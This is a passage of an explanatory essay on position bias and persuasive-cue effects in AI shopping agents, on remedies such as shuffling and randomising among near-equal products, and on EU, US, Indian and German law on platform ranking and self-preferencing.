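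The team has since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Newer models do better when one product is clearly best, but they still have strong position biases, which vary by model. The marketing site Agile Brand Guide describes the newer results in *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, which reports that GPT-4.1 picked one phone-case brand 63% of the time, while its successor picked that brand 5% of the time and a different one 95% of the time.

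A shop that has measured how one model responds to its pages may have to repeat the measurements after the model is updated. Updates also make it harder to correct past imbalances in exposure, because a seller that was far ahead last month may now be far behind.

### The price of a seller's sentence

Sellers can influence an agent through the wording of their listings. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of this influence in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They gave a model two matched products and added one sentence, the *cue*, to one of them. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model picked it only half the time. The price rise at that point is the cue's *price equivalent*. Each product carried the cue in half the trials and was listed first in half.

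The table shows results for GPT-4o and headphones.

| Sentence | Picked at equal price | Price rise that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's listing read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

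The two sentences in the last pair give the same information, but the positive version offset the largest price rise, 22.3%, which is almost $9 on a $40 kettle. A cue's content also mattered. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% price rise on headphones but only a 1.9% rise on a coffee machine.

For similar items, the middle column matters as much as the last. When two equally good kettles have the same price, the assistant nearly always picks the one described as scarce, but the description has almost no effect once prices differ by a few percent.

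Position also matters most when the products are otherwise alike. Across all the cue tests, GPT-4o took the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, where 50% would mean no preference. If position fully decided some choices and had no effect on the rest, it decided about one in eight. That average includes many trials in which a cue or a price gap decided the choice. When Buecheler and colleagues offered two products with no cue and the same price, every model nearly always took the first. For models that react strongly to price, such as GPT-4o, raising the first product's price by at most 3.2% cancelled this advantage. For GPT-4o mini, it took a 14% increase.

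Price equivalents are hard to compare between models, because any cue looks valuable when a model's choices barely depend on price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than twice the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the audit used only six pairs of products in each category and rephrasing the task moved some results by up to eight points.

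Sellers can influence an assistant's choice without lying. Buecheler and colleagues had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one description, and their effects on GPT-4o were equivalent to price changes of 2.3% to 8.0%. In ACES, GPT-4.1 rewrote the description of one product per category after seeing how well competing products sold. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The same text raised it by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller changed its text at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain if every seller did the same.

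### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models still differ in which position they favour. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools rather than goods. When two listings were neutral and otherwise alike, GPT-4o always picked the first, GPT-5.4-nano picked the first about 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second about 80% of the time.

Suppose a shop decides that kettle A should get 60% of exposure and kettle B 40%, so it lists A first for 60% of requests. If the models treat kettles as they treated those tools, A would get 56% of the recommendations from GPT-5.4-nano but only 44% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would recommend B more often. An even split would work with either model, because each kettle would hold each position half the time.

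Some models are less likely to pick the first option when the list is longer. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, most models picked the first option in a longer list only 2% to 10% of the time, but two small models, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, picked it 55.5% and 61.2% of the time.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with data on human shoppers, using 7,000 shopping sessions. The models inspected more products than people do, and a low rank reduced a product's chance of inspection less. Unlike people, though, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning (intermediate steps before an answer). A company that limits reasoning to save on computing may therefore make its assistant less fair to sellers.

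Other cues still strongly affect which product an assistant chooses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A social-influence cue multiplied the odds of choosing the target product by 15 to 220, depending on the provider. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to 63% at the low end of that range and 96% at the high end.

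### A simulated market of platforms and sellers

Affonso asks what happens if a platform and its sellers both learn to profit from such habits. The answer comes from a simulation with chosen parameters, and no real language model made any of the choices. Six sellers offer products of different quality, the platform sets the ranking and badges, and a formula stands in for the shopping agent:

perceived value = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

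The bias includes 0.90 for the top three positions, another 0.40 for first place and 1.20 for a badge. Affonso based these numbers loosely on ACES and other experiments. The platform and sellers try different strategies over 20,000 rounds and repeat the profitable ones. The table shows the average consumer surplus, defined here as the chosen product's quality minus its price.

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
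|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The loss would be 17.4% if the two effects added up. The actual loss is more than twice that because the platform sells the positions that trigger the bias, and persuasive descriptions work best in those positions. When quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, the sellers' efforts helped buyers, because better products earned more per sale and their makers could spend more on promotion. When the ranking depended only on bids, the same efforts cut consumer surplus by 69%.

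The assumptions produce much of this result. The platform earns money only from bids and never loses a dissatisfied shopper, so it has little reason to rank by quality. Quality and price also have little effect on the agent's choice. By the published numbers, together they separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05 (Affonso says 0.15), compared with 1.30 for being ranked first. In the fair market, the agent finds good products almost entirely because of the ranking and the badge.

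Without the biases, joint adaptation adds only 0.7 percentage points of harm, down from 19.7. But an unbiased agent with these parameters would choose nearly at random and leave buyers with a surplus of about 0.14, less than they get when everyone exploits the biases. The simulation gives a good reason to watch how platforms rank products for agents, but its 37.1% figure is not an estimate of losses in any real market.

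### Which remedies carry over

In ACES, telling the model to ignore position did not significantly change the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row's advantage in odds fell from 93% to 52%, but the preference for the third column grew.

**Shuffling the list** for each request works better. If two kettles are identical to the agent, each gets half of the recommendations, whichever position the model favors. The shop doesn't need to know the model's position bias or measure it again after an update. But if one kettle costs 2% more than an otherwise identical one, GPT-4o may still pick whichever comes first, so half of the buyers would pay the extra 2%.

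Shuffling also does not remove preferences for particular brands or sources. According to earlier research cited in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), agents favour some providers even among tools that do the same job. Shuffling does not stop agents from copying one another either. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents recommended songs whose order was shuffled for each agent. The results still became less predictable when agents could see earlier recommendations.

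**Averaging over repeated choices** can undo the benefit of shuffling for sellers. Suppose an agent picks kettle A in 55% of shuffled runs and kettle B in 45%. If the assistant repeats the choice and recommends the winner, A's share grows with the number of runs:

| Runs per shopper | A's share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% |

Averaging gives a more reliable estimate of which kettle the model prefers, which is good for buyers if the preference reflects quality. It also means that a kettle the model prefers only slightly gets all the recommendations again.

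Developers can also make a model less sensitive to the order of the items. *Ranked by Position* (2026) found two methods effective for recommenders that rank a whole list: a design that ignores the order of the items, and training that penalises a model when reordering them changes its ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) lists other methods, including choosing items one at a time and correcting the scores afterwards. These methods make the choice consistent, but the model may still pick the same one of two equally good kettles every time because of the kettle's name.

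An assistant that picks one product can share exposure fairly by **randomising among near-equal products**, which is stochastic ranking with a single place. The assistant scores the candidates, if necessary averaging over runs that list them in shuffled order, keeps those within a small margin of the best, and draws one at random. If four kettles score 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.60 and the margin is 0.02, the first three each get a third of the recommendations. Buyers lose 0.8% of relevance on average, and never more than the margin on any one recommendation.

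The margin creates a new sharp cutoff, since a kettle that scores 0.779 falls just outside it and has no chance of being picked. The assistant also has to merge duplicate listings before the draw, or a seller could get fifty entries by listing the same product fifty times. Only the assistant's operator can do all this, because a shop can shuffle the list it sends but can't control how someone else's agent chooses from it.

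An assistant could soften the all-or-nothing outcome by naming three kettles instead of one. If eight are equally good and it picks three at random, each reaches 37.5% of buyers instead of 12.5%. Buyers then choose among the three, and they tend to prefer the first one named, so the assistant should also shuffle the order.

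## Legal duties on platforms that rank

The law mostly requires platforms to disclose their ranking criteria and forbids the most powerful ones from favouring themselves. A platform that always ranks one of two equally good kettles above the other probably breaks no law, provided it has no stake in the higher-ranked brand and has explained roughly how it ranks.

### What platforms must disclose

The EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that reach consumers through marketplaces, app stores, booking sites and search engines. Article 5 requires a marketplace of any size to state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others, though it doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. If sellers can pay for a higher place, the marketplace must explain how payment affects the order. Article 7 requires it to describe any different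 treatment it gives its own products.

If a marketplace's terms name relevance, price and past sales as the main parameters, they may well satisfy Article 5. But a seller still can't tell from them that a rival's kettle ranks first because of one extra sale, or that second place brings 37% less exposure.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) explains that the Commission considers much of the regulation redundant because newer laws cover the same issues. The repeal has not passed, so Article 5 remains in force. Member states' views on the repeal were converging by June 2026, according to *Guidance for further work* (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Council agreed its position on the whole package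 on 21 October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. It exempts small companies. It also covers only services that publish what their users supply, so it excludes a shop that sells only its own stock and a newspaper that ranks only its own articles. The Act has no direct equivalent of Article 7 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation. If the proposed repeal of that regulation passes, a mid-sized marketplace may no longer have to describe how it favours its own brand.

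Article 38 of the DSA requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This protects users, but it can make exposure less equal. Suppose half of shoppers prefer kettle A and half prefer kettle B. A personalised list that shows everyone their favourite first gives each kettle an average exposure of 0.815 under the DCG weights. A list without profiling that always puts A first gives A an exposure of 1 and B an exposure of 0.63. A random order would return both to an average of 0.815, but Article 38 doesn't require one.

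### Google Shopping

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. Google showed its own price comparison service in an illustrated box at or near the top of the page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary links, which Google's algorithms tended to demote. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four of the results.

The Commission's evidence on position bias showed that the first ordinary result received about 35% of clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two received about 1%. Relevance alone could not explain the difference, because moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

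The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024 (case C-48/22 P). It also held that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by treating its own products better than its competitors'. The Commission has to show that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and can restrict competition, given the circumstances of the market. The duty therefore binds only dominant companies, and proving a breach takes a long time; the Commission opened this investigation in 2010.

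The remedy required Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display rival comparison services as it used for its own. It set no share of exposure. Google's compliance is still in dispute. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had ended the abuse. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* mentions a damages case in which a Stockholm court found that the abuse never stopped.

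### The Digital Markets Act

The EU designed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to be quicker to enforce. It binds *gatekeepers*, companies that the Commission designates mainly by size. The thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties, and requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" for such ranking.

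On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule. The decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land describes its test as having three parts:

- Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears with the search results.
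- Third parties offer similar services that also appear there.
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

Google argued that two services are similar only if users see them as alternatives. The Commission used a broader test, comparing the services' tasks and functions. Unlike the test in most fairness research, it does not measure whether the services are equally relevant to the person searching.

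"Ranking" in the decision means every kind of relative prominence, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, and whether it has pictures or buttons. This reflects real attention better than a position number does, but the Commission did not turn it into a measure of exposure. It also held that Google can't, without justification, require rivals to become its business partners as a condition of equal prominence. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

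Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence or by removing the extra prominence from its own. The second option is a form of levelling down, the weakness that Do and colleagues saw in judging fairness by inequality alone. The first does not settle how to rank the rivals against each other, for example when ten comparison sites qualify for the same kind of box and one has to come first.

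The decision gave Google 60 days to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at 21 September if the period began on the day of adoption. If Google misses the deadline, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Based on Google's 2025 turnover of about €357 billion, the maximum would be about €49 million a day, and ten days at that rate would exceed the original fine.

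When the European Commission announced this fine and a second one over Google's app store, it said Google was already testing changes that were "substantial progress towards compliance" (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Industry groups said the same day that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved (CER, *Joint Industry Statement*, 2026). By 8 September, Google planned to make its European search service worse rather than risk further fines, according to Washenko's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* (2026). Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) covers Google's appeal against a separate order about sharing search data.

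The decision doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the Commission is still discussing with the company. Independent shopping agents may fall outside the DMA altogether. Göhsl notes that the DMA's definition of an intermediation service requires a contract with both the consumer and the seller, but an agent can visit a shop's website and buy a kettle without an agreement with the shop. The DMA takes this definition from the P2B Regulation, so Göhsl suggests that legislators use that regulation's repeal to write a definition that includes agents.

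### Amazon's featured offer

Sellers competing to be the *featured offer* on an Amazon product page all sell the same product, so their offers are about as similar as items can be. The European Commission suspected Amazon of favouring its own retail business and sellers who paid for its delivery service, and in December 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Amazon instead of imposing a fine.

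Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer if one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. The first promise lasts five years and the second lasts seven. Both apply in the European Economic Area except Italy, where the national authority had already imposed its own remedies. If Amazon breaks them, the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving a breach of competition law.

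Equal treatment here means applying the same criteria to every seller. If two sellers offer a kettle with identical delivery, one for €40.00 and the other for €39.99, Amazon can feature the cheaper one every time. The second featured offer doesn't help the losing seller either, because it must differ from the first, and Amazon may leave out a near-identical one. The measure gives shoppers a wider choice, so it serves diversity more than fairness between similar items.

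The commitments include an unusual requirement that Amazon review how it presents the second offer if that offer doesn't attract enough attention from consumers. The Commission's announcement doesn't give a number for how much attention is enough.

In November 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted similar commitments from Amazon. Amazon must apply non-discriminatory criteria when it selects the featured offer, and an independent trustee monitors whether it does. These commitments also don't require Amazon to divide the featured position between equally good offers.

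### The American monopoly case

The US has no general law against self-preferencing. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 suit against Amazon relies mainly on monopoly law, under which the FTC must show that Amazon has monopoly power and maintained it by excluding competitors. The FTC alleges that Amazon ranked its own products above better ones. It also alleges that when sellers charge less on other sites, Amazon punishes them by pushing their products down the search results or taking away the featured offer. A kettle could then lose most of its exposure while remaining just as relevant to Amazon's shoppers.

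In 2024, Judge John Chun allowed most of the FTC's case against Amazon to proceed, dismissed some state-law claims, and decided to hold a separate trial on remedies if Amazon loses. According to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, Amazon asked the court on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the parties have also argued over whether delays in a related California case should postpone the trial. On 30 November, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) still gave the trial date as 29 March 2027, in Seattle, before a judge without a jury. The FTC's suit over advertising prices is a separate case.

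### Rules that protect third parties from one another

India and Germany have rules that can apply even when the platform has no product of its own in the ranking.

India's Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules of 2020 require marketplaces to explain their main ranking parameters. Marketplaces must also describe any differences in how they treat goods or sellers of the same category, but this duty does not require them to end those differences.

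The country's foreign investment rules go further for marketplaces with foreign owners, such as Amazon and Walmart-owned Flipkart. These companies must provide services such as storage, delivery and advertising to sellers in a fair and non-discriminatory way. A marketplace discriminates if it gives one seller terms that it doesn't give others "in similar circumstances". The rules don't define that phrase. Their list of services is open-ended but doesn't mention ranking.

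Investigators for India's competition authority found that Amazon and Flipkart gave preferential listing to selected sellers, Reuters reported in 2024. The findings are not a final ruling. Amazon held indirect stakes in some of the sellers, so part of the complaint resembles self-preferencing.

Germany's State Media Treaty of 2020 deals with news. It binds *media intermediaries*, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present journalism from third parties and have at least a million monthly users in Germany. They must publish the central criteria of their selection and how they weigh them. Section 94 then forbids them to discriminate against journalistic offers whose visibility they strongly influence. A publisher has to show one of two things:

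- The platform systematically departed from its published criteria, for or against a particular offer, without an objective reason.
- The criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder some offers.

In the derailment example, an aggregator that says it puts the newest report first can always rank the website's rewrite above the local paper's original, because it is following its own rule. The paper would have to argue that the rule unfairly hinders outlets that do their own reporting. This might succeed, but the treaty sets no threshold for how much lost exposure is unfair. Except in obvious cases, the media authorities act only if a publisher complains, and a publisher can rarely see how often its rivals were ranked first.

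### How the duties compare with the fairness criteria

None of these rules requires platforms to give equal exposure to equally relevant third-party items. The table matches each conduct duty with the criterion it most resembles.

| Rule | What counts as equal treatment | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping remedy | Same methods for Google's service and its rivals | Fairness between two groups, judged by procedure |
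| DMA, Article 6(5) | Same prominence for services with the same function | Demographic parity between the gatekeeper and rivals, without a number |
| Amazon's commitments | Same criteria for all sellers of a product | Meritocratic fairness |
| India's investment rules | Same terms for sellers in similar circumstances | Dwork's rule for similar individuals |
| German State Media Treaty, Section 94 | Consistent use of published criteria that don't unfairly hinder anyone | Meritocratic fairness, with a check on the criteria |

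Plain sorting by relevance satisfies meritocratic fairness. The Indian wording comes closest in principle to individual fairness, but it concerns the terms of services rather than positions in the ranking.

The second sentence of Article 6(5) is the most likely starting point for a broader duty in the EU. If "non-discriminatory conditions" also rules out discrimination between third parties, a gatekeeper would need a reason for always favouring one of two equally relevant kettles. But the sentence refers to "such ranking", which may limit the duty to rankings where the gatekeeper competes with others. The Google case didn't settle the question, because every part of its test depends on the gatekeeper having a service of its own.

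### Should the law go further?

The best argument for a duty to share exposure is that a seller loses the same amount whoever owns the winning product. Whether present law applies depends on the platform's motive or market power, but an arbitrary tie-break can lose a small firm as many sales as favouritism can. Shoppers would lose little if the duty covered only near-ties, since rotating the six similar kettles lowered DCG by 0.8%. Large platforms record what they show, so a regulator could check the positions of a sample of products without reading any code.

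The main difficulty is that the platform produces the relevance scores. Suppose a law said that listings within 0.01 of each other in relevance must get exposure within 10% of each other. For the six kettles with scores from 0.80 to 0.75, the first could get at most 1.1⁵, or 1.61, times the exposure of the last, compared with 2.81 times under plain sorting. But the platform could rescale the scores to run from 1 to 0. Neighbouring kettles would then be 0.2 apart, so the law would no longer apply to any of them, although their order hadn't changed. To prevent this, a regulator would have to prescribe how platforms measure relevance.

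Lawmakers who imposed a duty of fair exposure would also have to decide whether it protects listings or sellers, and whether original reporting deserves more exposure than a rewrite. In the US, such a duty could conflict with free speech protections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select and order other people's posts according to their own standards. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Many product recommenders are closer to that kind of feed than a news page with editors is.

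A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. Regulators could require the largest marketplaces to disclose how they break ties and to report how exposure is divided among products whose scores differ by less than the platform's own margin of error. Platforms couldn't use the evasion described above, because stretching the scores would also stretch the margin of error. The reports would depend on an honest estimate of that margin, but they would show how much exposure is at stake before anyone legislates on how to share it.
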